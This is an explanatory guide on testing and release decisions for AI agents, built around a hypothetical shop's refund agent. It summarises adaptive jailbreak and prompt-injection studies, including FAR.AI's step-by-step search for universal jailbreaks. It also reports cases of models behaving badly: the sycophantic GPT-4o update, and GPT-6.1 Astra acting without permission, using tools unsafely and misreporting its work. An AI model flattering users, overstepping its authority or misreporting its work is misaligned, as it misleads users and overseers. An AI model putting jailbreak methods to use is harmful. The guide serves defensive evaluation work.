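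Attacks can succeed far more often when attackers adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences based on careful wording of the prompt had attack success rates as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. In a competition with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

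Models have improved since then, and many fixed sets no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic has stopped reporting one benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that a capable enough adaptive attacker could still reliably trick models that had done well on public benchmarks. Every model tested became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable. The researchers switched off the external safeguards around the Gemini models and used harmless test goals, so their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

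It also matters which model an "adaptive" attacker practised on. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models before the testers used it on Opus 5. It might have done better if it had practised on Opus 5 itself.

Adaptive tests can also make a system look weaker than it is in use. Anthropic points out that its attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts, whereas real attackers usually don't know the system's details and risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair point about a hidden instruction on a web page, whose author may never find out what happened. It applies less to the shop, because anyone can open the chat window, see the agent's replies and practise for as long as the shop allows.

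### The cost of breaking a system

Given enough attempts, attackers may break both weak and strong systems. The attack success rate then no longer shows which system is better, but the effort attackers need still does. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that testers eventually broke every system they tried, but the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months.

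FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures effort in dollars. Its leaderboard of July 2026 ranks four models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the method:

1. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.
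2. They tried every candidate on eight harmful requests in each of five fields. A candidate stayed in the running for a field if it worked on at least half of them.
3. They tried the remaining candidates on 24 new requests per field, again requiring success on at least half.
4. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the field and counted those that reached 75% as universal.
5. They divided the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it had found.

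Starting with eight requests keeps the test affordable, because most candidates fail early and only a few need the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

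For the last two models, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak. They estimate that finding one by this method, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200, a statistical lower bound at 95% confidence. A longer search that still found nothing would raise that bound. The same bound applies to Grok and Gemini in biology, where the search also found no universal jailbreak.

Skill made a large difference. Against Grok, 77% of the tester's candidates were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. A skilled attacker would therefore probably pay much less than $58.

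The price also depends on what the calculation assumes about the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average cost of $24 for hacking requests to Grok. For the same requests, Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who tries the candidates one at a time until one proves reliable, which costs $206. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay $954. The ranking of the models stays the same, but prices, like rates, should be reported with a description of the attacker.

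All these figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The researchers left out adaptive attacks and tested only direct misuse by users, so the results don't cover prompt injection. Compared with human labels, their automated graders missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, so there may be more working jailbreaks than the table shows. FAR.AI says that a poor result on the leaderboard proves a model is easy to break, but a good result doesn't certify that it is secure.

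The shop can do a similar calculation for its refund agent, since the leaderboard doesn't measure how hard it is to cheat one. Suppose an automated attempt costs the attacker 5 cents and succeeds 0.1% of the time. The first forbidden refund then costs about $50 on average, more than the $40 the shop pays for a typical refund, so an attacker who stopped there would usually lose money. But the attacker can reuse the wording that worked. If it works half the time, each further refund costs 10 cents on average. The attacker pays to find the wording only once, so the shop has to limit what someone can gain from a successful attack.

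### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, although defences for specific cases are improving (*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also said that the problem may never be fully solved. Developers should therefore assume that some attempts will succeed, and their requirements should include a limit on the damage that any one success may do.

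*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and each makes the agent less flexible.

| Design | How it works | Cost in usefulness |
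|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of approved actions and never reads their results | The agent rejects legitimate requests that the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | It can't change the plan in response to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Some tasks can't be divided this way |
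| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model without tools reads the text for it | The first model may struggle to plan work on text it can't read |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any untrusted data arrives | It can't look at the data to judge whether the answer is complete |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't address details in the message |

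The drawback in the last row follows from the design itself, and the others come from the paper's case studies. How much each drawback matters depends on the task. A fixed list of actions removes most of the benefit of an assistant that searches a computer for loosely described files. An email assistant would lose little from the dual-model design, because it should never take new instructions from incoming emails.

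The designs also leave different gaps. Under "plan, then execute", hidden instructions can't add an action to the plan, but they can still change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email. This design also doesn't protect against attacks by the user, and the shop's most likely attackers are its customers.

Separating text from tools controls which actions an attacker can trigger. Developers need other limits to control how much harm a permitted action can do:

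- Narrow permissions give the agent access only to the records and functions that the current task needs.
- Spending caps limit the money it can move per payment, per customer and per day.
- Retry limits stop an attacker from trying until something works.
- Confirmation puts a person between the decision and the action. Because of approval fatigue, developers should save it for rare and important actions.
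- Logs record what the agent read and did, so that staff can recognise an attack, stop it and find everyone it affected.

### Three limits for the refund agent

#### Keep the model away from the payment

The model that talks to customers should not be able to send money. It can fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The payment program then applies its own checks and accepts only orders that belong to the signed-in customer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for a furniture shop's chatbot, so that no customer can make it act on someone else's order.

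An attacker who took complete control of the model could then only submit forms about their own orders. The worst they could do is lie about something the program can't check, such as by claiming that a kettle arrived broken. They could tell the same lie to a member of staff, so the attack gains them little. The drawback is that honest customers whose problem doesn't fit the list have to wait for a person.

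The shop should also keep product reviews out of the pages the agent searches, since anyone can write one, although the agent then can't tell customers what other buyers thought of a product.

#### Cap the money

The payment program already stops when refunds reach $500,000 in a day. Refunds normally total $400,000 a day, so an attacker could take $100,000 before the program stopped. The shop therefore requires staff to approve any refund that brings a customer's total above $100 in any 30 days. An attacker can now take at most $100 per account in that period without approval, however persuasive the messages are. If 3% of the 10,000 daily refunds exceed the cap, staff must review 300 more cases a day, and those customers wait longer for their money.

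#### Limit the retries

The agent decides on at most three refund requests per order, and staff handle any further ones. The payment program has to keep this count across conversations, because otherwise an attacker could reset it by starting a new one. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of three succeeds about 0.3% of the time. An attacker who wants 1,000 attempts now needs 334 real orders. With the $100 cap, an attacker gains at most about 30 cents per order on average. The limit inconveniences customers who explain a valid claim badly three times, though staff may understand them better than the agent did.

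These averages no longer apply once an attacker finds wording that works every time. The most the shop can lose is then

cap per account × number of accounts used before someone stops the attack.

Monitoring the logs can limit how many accounts receive money. A program can compare the messages behind recent refunds and alert staff when many accounts send similar text. If staff can stop the payments before a 51st account receives money, the attack costs at most $5,000.

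The limit of two forbidden refunds a day covers ordinary use. The head of finance can turn this into a second requirement, that a single attack may cost the shop no more than $5,000 even if every attempt succeeds. Developers can test the caps without knowing the attack success rate. In the test copy of the shop's systems, they can replace the model with a short program that always requests the largest refund, run it from hundreds of accounts, and add up what the payment program pays before the alert goes out and staff stop it.

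## What test shows that the requirement is met?

The shop meets its limit of 1 forbidden refund in 100,000 conversations only if the agent attempts one in at most 1 conversation in 1,000, the policy check stops 95% of those and reviewers stop 80% of the rest. So far the developers have only assumed these figures. They need tests that a bad system would probably fail and a good one would probably pass.

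### What a clean test shows

Suppose evaluators run the agent on n different conversations and find no forbidden refunds. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the smaller the chance. It falls to 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

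p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because an agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Showing that the agent's rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, or a day and a half of the shop's traffic. Showing that the rate of disclosed home addresses is below its limit of 1 in 73 million would take about 219 million, or three years of traffic.

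### Allowing some failures

A test that allows no failures can reject an agent that is well within its limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, completes 3,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰). The other 78% of the time, the shop would hold back an agent that meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk.

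A longer test that allows some failures can lower the producer's risk without raising the consumer's. If an agent passes with at most c failures in n runs, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = the sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Agent at 0.02% passes | Agent at 0.05% passes | Agent at 0.1% passes |
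|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| 10,500 | 5 | 98% | 57% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 12 | almost always | 79% | 4% |

The head of finance, who answers for the losses, decides how often an agent whose failure rate is right at the limit may pass the test. The developers estimate their agent's actual failure rate. Evaluators then look for the smallest test that keeps to the head of finance's decision and that an agent with the estimated rate would usually pass. The test needs 6,300 runs if the developers expect a rate of 0.02%, and 20,000 if they expect 0.05%.

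An agent whose failure rate is right at the limit almost always fails the test. Removing the outdated returns page brought the estimated rate of the shop's agent down only to about 0.1%, so the developers should reduce it further before they pay for the test, perhaps by having customers select the order on screen.

Human reviewers only have to judge the conversations that lead to a refund, about one in 20. That comes to about 1,000 refunds, which takes 17 hours at a minute each. If the reviewers miss one forbidden refund in ten, the evaluators have to lower the number of allowed failures from 12 to 10.

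The shop has to set the plan before the test starts. Evaluators may stop at the 13th failure, since the agent can no longer pass. They must not stop early because the results look good, or add runs after a narrow miss, since either would give a bad agent extra chances to pass.

### Many runs of a few prompts

The rule of three assumes independent runs, and 100 runs of the same conversation are far from independent. Suppose 0.6% of conversations fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 0.3%, three times the agent's limit. A test of 3,000 different conversations would almost always find a failure. But if evaluators ran 30 conversations 100 times each, there would be an 83% chance that none of the 30 was affected (0.994³⁰), and the agent would pass after 3,000 runs without a failure.

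A standard correction shows how little the repeats add. If each conversation runs m times and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same conversation, N runs are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For this agent ρ is about 0.5, so the 3,000 runs are worth about 60. A release test should therefore run each conversation once.

Several grades on one conversation cause the same problem. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) graded each conversation with a bank's support agent on five points. It calculated margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random, keeping each conversation's five grades together.

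Runs can also affect each other through the test system. Anthropic advises starting each run from a clean environment, because leftover files or a shortage of memory can make many runs fail together. Leftovers can also improve results, as in some of Anthropic's internal tests, where Claude gained an advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier runs. In the shop's test copy, a refund left over from one run could lead the agent to refuse the next request for the same order, which would make the agent look safer than it is.

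### Comparing two versions

Developers often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Finding out takes fewer runs if both versions handle the same conversations. Suppose both handle the same 1,000 refund requests, and the old version fails on 30 and the new one on 18. If these were two separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

Now suppose that both versions fail on 14 of the requests, only the old one fails on 16, and only the new one fails on 4. The 14 shared failures don't show which version is better, so evaluators look at the 20 requests that only one version failed. If the versions were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed each of these requests, and a split of 16 to 4 or wider would occur only about 1% of the time. The same totals are now strong evidence of an improvement, because the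 comparison no longer depends on how difficult the requests were.

The developers should also read the four conversations that only the new version got wrong. Some of these failures may be due to chance, but the change may have caused others. The comparison can't replace the release test, because a better version can still be over the limit.

Running the same version several times shows how large a difference between versions must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. Alcobaça and colleagues ran one unchanged configuration six times, and its combined failure score had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. So they drew no conclusions from gaps of 0.8 to 4.1 points between versions that stored the model's numbers with different precision. Changing how much the model reasoned moved the score by about 11 points, far more than chance would explain.

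### Too many gates

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that blocks a release when test results miss the acceptance criterion. The shop may want gates for late refunds, wrong orders, refused customers, response times and much else. If each of 20 gates independently has a 5% chance of blocking a sound release, the chance that at least one blocks it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance is lower if the gates use the same conversations, because their errors overlap.

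Developers who get used to false alarms start to ignore them or repeat a test until it passes. Repeating is dangerous because an agent at the 0.1% limit has about a 4% chance of passing the 20,000-run test once, but about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The risk is the same if the shop tests ten versions, all at the limit, and releases whichever one passes.

The shop can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of a fault before a gate blocks a release. With a false alarm rate of 0.25% per gate, 20 gates would wrongly block about 5% of sound releases, but each gate would need more runs to catch real faults as reliably as before. The shop can instead repeat a failed test once on fresh conversations and block the release only if the second test also fails. This also cuts a 5% false alarm rate to 0.25%, but a gate that catches a real fault 90% of the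 time would then catch it only 81% of the time. For severe failures, such as disclosed addresses, one confirmed case should block the release without a second test.

The shop also doesn't need a gate for everything it measures. It can track response times or tone without blocking a release over them.

### Testing the refund system in parts

An end-to-end test of the refund system would need 300,000 runs without a failure, and a system with half the allowed failure rate would still fail the test 78% of the time. To lower that risk as before, the shop would need 2 million runs, with up to 12 failures allowed. Reviewers would have to decide on about 100,000 refunds. Testing each part separately takes far less work.

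| Part | Limit | Test | Passes with | Chance of passing at the limit | Chance of passing at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Attempts a forbidden refund in 0.1% of conversations | 20,000 fresh conversations | At most 12 failures | 4% | 79% |
| Policy check | Misses 5% of forbidden refunds | 400 known bad refunds | At most 12 missed | 4% | 79% |
| Reviewers | Miss 20% of those that pass the check | 100 planted cases | At most 13 missed | 5% | 88% |

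To test the policy check, developers take 400 refunds that people have confirmed as forbidden and replay them through the payment program in the test copy. The refunds all have to be different because the program always treats the same refund the same way. To test the reviewers, evaluators plant forbidden refunds that have already passed the check, with the payments switched off. At one planted refund per 500 refunds, reviewers see about 20 planted refunds a day, and the test takes five days.

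If the whole system exceeds its limit, at least one part must exceed its own, and that part has at most a 5% chance of passing. Using three tests therefore doesn't make the shop more likely to accept a bad system, but it does increase the chance of rejecting a good one. If every part were at half its limit, the system would be at an eighth of its limit, yet all three parts would pass only about 55% of the time. Larger tests or the rule about repeating a failed test would make such rejections less likely.

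These results hold only if the cases in each test are a fair sample of the failures that reach that part in real use. Suppose developers collect the 400 bad refunds from the old agent's failures. About two thirds are late refunds caused by the outdated page, and the date check stops all of them. If the check misses 7.5% of the other bad refunds, it misses 2.5% overall and will probably pass. But the developers have since removed the page, so late refunds have almost disappeared. The check misses 7.5% of the forbidden refunds the agent still attempts, which is over its limit.

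The developers therefore need bad refunds from the current agent, in the same mix as the failures found in the 20,000 random runs. They will know that mix only roughly, because an agent can fail at most 12 of those runs and still pass.

### Rates too low to test

Two 1993 papers argue that testing alone can't show the very low failure rates that aircraft and nuclear plants need. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years for a failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that such reliability is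 hard to demonstrate this way.

Some engineers hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each version failed once in a million executions, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But independence is just as hard to test. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with two failing together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

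The shop avoids this mistake by testing its reviewers on refunds that have already passed the check. This is practical because the shop only has to show a miss rate below 20%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how confident a clean test should make someone who had no opinion about the program beforehand. If the program has run without failure for a time t₀, they put the chance that it will run for a further time t at

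t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If the shop counts conversations instead of hours, 300,000 without a failure would give it a 60% chance that the next 200,000, a day's traffic, will also be failure-free. Testers would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of another billion. People who already have good reasons to trust the program need less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons.

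Littlewood and Strigini find such reasons hard to justify. If a development method had produced ten successful programs out of ten, their formula would put its chance of succeeding again at 11/12, or about 92%. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Since a fix can introduce a new fault, failure-free runs before the fix are weaker evidence about the fixed program.

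Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but take little time to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their billion-flight target would take 1.1 million years for a system that acts ten times a second, but only 16 days for one that acts once a month. The shop can also shorten testing by running thousands of copies of its agent at once.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible, but point out that doubts about the test setup and the program that judges the outputs then matter more. With enough money, the shop could run 219 million conversations to look for disclosed addresses. But if its grader didn't recognise an address split across two messages, a clean result would leave that kind of disclosure untested. Littlewood and Strigini also reject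 the fixed limits on what testing can show, 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, that others have attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and the evidence testers can collect.

The shop protects home addresses with a rule in code that lets the agent open only the current customer's record. To test this, developers can replace the model with a program that requests other customers' records and check that every request fails. They can also inspect the code, or even prove that it follows the rule. However, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof covers a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For example, if the sign-in system attached the wrong customer to a conversation, code that followed the rule would still open the wrong record.

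### A release gate with five measures

The gate that Maiorano described in March 2026 tested the marketing assistant every time developers merged a change into the main version of the code. The gate approved a version only if it met all five targets. It rejected a version if any measure fell below 70% of its target, and held all other versions for engineers to examine.

| Measure | Target | Outright rejection |
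|---|---|---|
| Tests completed without a detected problem | At least 80% | Below 56% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of earlier messages | At least 90% | Below 63% |
| Response time that 95% of answers stay within | Under 15 seconds | Unclear |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% |
| Answers that cite a source when they need one | At least 80% | Below 56% |

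In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate approved 36, rejected 2 for missing citations, and held none for examination. The other four measures never changed a decision, so the study gives no evidence about how well they detect a bad version. The system was still in internal use, so there were no results from outside customers to compare with the gate's decisions.

The tests were too few to show a low failure rate. The main set grew from 59 to 133 tests, and even passing all 133 would only put the failure rate below about 2%. The safety score was exactly 97.0% in every run with 59 or 86 tests, which matches one failure in 33 safety tests. If there were 33 safety tests, the true failure rate could have been as high as 14%.

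Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts on 60 individual tests with those of two people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.359 with each other, but only 0.167 and 0.000 with the gate. Part of the reason is that the gate had failed 16 answers for being slow, which the people couldn't tell from the text. Slowness doesn't explain why the gate accepted bad answers, however. A language model used as a second grader rejected 9 of the 40 answers the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features and cut-off text. Maiorano concludes that the two methods complement each other, but a team relying on the gate alone may be letting bad answers through.

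The gate's code needs testing too. The paper's sample code fails a version if any measure is below its threshold, even response time, where lower is better. As printed, it would reject any version that answered within 15 seconds. The 36 approvals can't have come from this code, which Maiorano offers only as an illustration. The shop can catch such errors by running its gate on one version that should pass and several that should fail, each for a different reason.

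### Simulated customers at Nubank

The Brazilian bank Nubank tests new versions of its support agents on simulated customers before real ones meet them. Alcobaça and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Developers state what a change should improve and fix the result it has to achieve.
2. A language model plays customers who react to the agent's replies. Invented answers replace the results of the bank's tools, so no real card or account changes.
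3. The current and new versions both talk to simulated customers under the same settings, and the same graders judge both.
4. If the new version achieves the required result, it goes on to a live A/B test, in which some real customers get the new version and others the old.

Developers wanted an agent that handles bank cards to make fewer unnecessary transfers to human staff. The first version made them in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, but a fourth lowered the rate to 16.0%. Because the tests used simulated customers, the three worse revisions did not affect real ones.

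In the live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent. But the test compared the new agent with an older one that handled only card deliveries, so it doesn't show whether the improvement from 22.4% to 16.0% in simulation also occurred with real customers.

Nubank then tried 29 combinations of models and settings in over 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it chose did better than the current one on some measures, but it failed to look up information properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the current model. Developers improved the new model's instructions before the live test. In that test, the share of sessions completed without a human agent rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in customer satisfaction. The simulation was most useful here for finding a weakness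 early enough to fix it.

Evidence that simulated scores track real ones is still limited. Across four versions of the card-delivery agent, the correlation was 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. A simpler simulator ranked the best version last, so the rankings depend heavily on how engineers build the simulated customers.

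The simulated customers also wrote too much, typically 111 words over six messages, compared with 19 words over three messages for real customers. Because the tools' answers were invented, the simulation couldn't reveal faults in the bank's own systems. The shop can avoid that problem by connecting simulated customers to its test copy, with the real payment program and copied orders.

Nubank's method is good for choosing between versions whose failure rates are in the tens of per cent. It used 250 simulated conversations per version to check the simulator, and even 250 conversations without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below 1.2%. The shop could use the method to decide which version to put through the 20,000-run test.

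### Fast checks and the release test

The full release test takes at least a week, so developers also need a fast check they can run after every change.

| | Fast check | Release test |
|---|---|---|
| When | After every change to the code, instructions, model or policy pages | Before a release |
| Cases | Past failures, valid refunds the agent must still pay, and ordinary tests of the payment program | 20,000 fresh conversations, 400 bad refunds and 100 planted cases |
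| Duration | Minutes | At least a week |
| What a pass shows | The change hasn't badly broken anything the check covers | Each part is probably within its limit |

Fast checks are mainly the tests in the regression suite. Anthropic expects an agent to pass nearly 100% of these, so any drop is a warning. It keeps them separate from capability tests, which start with a low pass rate and measure progress on tasks that are still difficult for the agent. Once the agent reliably passes a capability test, the test can join the regression suite.

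A small check can detect a frequent failure. Suppose the shop reruns the eight conversations that led to late refunds, ten times each. If the outdated page came back and the agent paid late refunds in 20% of these runs, the chance of seeing no late refunds in 80 runs would be less than one in 10 million. But a check this small could easily miss a change that doubled the overall failure rate from 0.05% to 0.1%.

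Maiorano's gate was small enough to run after every change. A typical run took about seven minutes, and each extra test added about six seconds. At six seconds each, 20,000 conversations would take about 33 hours to run one after another, though the shop could run many at once.

Fast checks run so often that they need a low false alarm rate. If developers make 20 changes a day, a check that wrongly fails 5% of them will interrupt someone about once a day. The shop can allow an occasional failure in tests that depend on the model, but none in tests of the payment program, which should give the same result every time.

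Developers may not have to repeat the whole release test when something changes afterward. If they change only the instructions to reviewers, they need new planted cases, but the results for the agent and the policy check still hold. If they change the policy check, different refunds will reach the reviewers, so they have to retest both the check and the reviewers. A new model can produce new kinds of forbidden refund, so they have to retest all three parts.

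## How is the release decided, and what happens afterwards?

Even if the new refund agent passes the release test, the head of finance still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to release it to customers. Some of what matters to that decision won't be in the test results.

### What the decision-maker needs to see

Suppose the release test gives these invented results.

| Part | Result | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound | Limit |
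|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts a forbidden refund | 9 in 20,000 conversations | 0.045% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| Policy check misses it | 8 of 400 | 2% | 3.6% | 5% |
| Reviewers miss it too | 11 of 100 | 11% | 18% | 20% |

At the estimated rates, customers would receive about 0.2 forbidden refunds a day. If every rate were at its upper bound, they would receive about one a day, which is still below the limit of two. Evaluators should put these daily counts at the top of their report, because the head of finance set the limit as a daily count.

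Known gaps come next, with numbers where possible. For example, the test included only 40 gift returns, all handled correctly, and the shop expects 2,000 a day in January. Those figures are easier to act on than "We tested few gift returns." Forty clean runs show only that the failure rate on gift returns is below about 7%. At 7%, gift returns would add about 140 attempted forbidden refunds a day to the 90 already expected, which would put the agent over its limit.

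Evaluators should also pass on doubts that nobody has measured, such as a tester's impression that the agent has become too eager to please.

Safety-critical industries often organise such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as a goal the company is working towards, and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Its guidelines cover training runs, but the shop can use the same form for a release. For home addresses, the claim would be that the agent can't open another customer's record. The evidence is that every attempt in the test copy failed. The known weakness is that the sign-in system could attach the wrong customer to a conversation.

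Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so these details may change.

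### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When the shop might choose it |
|---|---|
| Ship | Every part passes, and the known gaps could cause little harm |
| Ship with limits | Every part passes, but the test barely covered gift returns, so staff handle those |
| Fix and retest | The policy check misses too many refunds for the wrong order, and developers know why |
| Withhold | The agent reveals a home address, and nobody can explain how |

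Any limit on what the agent is released to handle needs its own test. If staff are to handle gift returns, for example, the agent has to recognise them. An agent that recognised 90% of gift returns would still decide the 10% it missed, which would be 200 a day in January.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access but no step-by-step human guidance, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. The company therefore required stronger safeguards for the release and reserves the model's most powerful cybersecurity features for approved defenders and researchers.

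OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier model trained for long-running tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update.

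Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, including tests of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception but used them mostly to track progress. A few people were uneasy about the update, but its measurements were good, and the company chose to release it.

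OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also relied on users' ratings and preferences. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well when users judge it, so a larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have produced equally encouraging results.

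The shop could easily repeat this mistake. Customers who receive a forbidden refund are happy with the service, so an agent that pays more of these refunds may raise the satisfaction score.

OpenAI changed its release rules in several ways:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release.
- Testers' impressions and indirect measurements can block it too, even when the A/B test looks good.
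- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

Under the second rule, the shop will rarely ship if every objection blocks a release, because experienced testers can probably find something odd about every version. But if managers can overrule objections freely, the rule has no effect. The shop can settle this beforehand by agreeing to run a small test for each objection. If a tester finds the agent too eager to please, evaluators can write 200 conversations in which customers push for refunds they aren't owed, and compare how the old and new versions respond.

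### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them.

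Press accounts based on a Wall Street Journal report add detail. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. None of these accounts includes a failure rate, the number of test runs or the level the model had to reach.

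Jain said the decision involved a trade-off, because OpenAI wants a model to stay within its authority but also to keep working when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI calls giving up too easily laziness. When an agent lacks a password, for example, a lazy model abandons the task too soon, while an overly persistent one may use someone else's password. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

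The refund agent has a similar trade-off between granting forbidden refunds and wrongly refusing customers, so the shop set a separate limit for each.

A developer that withholds a version can still use the work that went into it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to build later GPT-6 versions on the same base model, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

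### Reviews between stages

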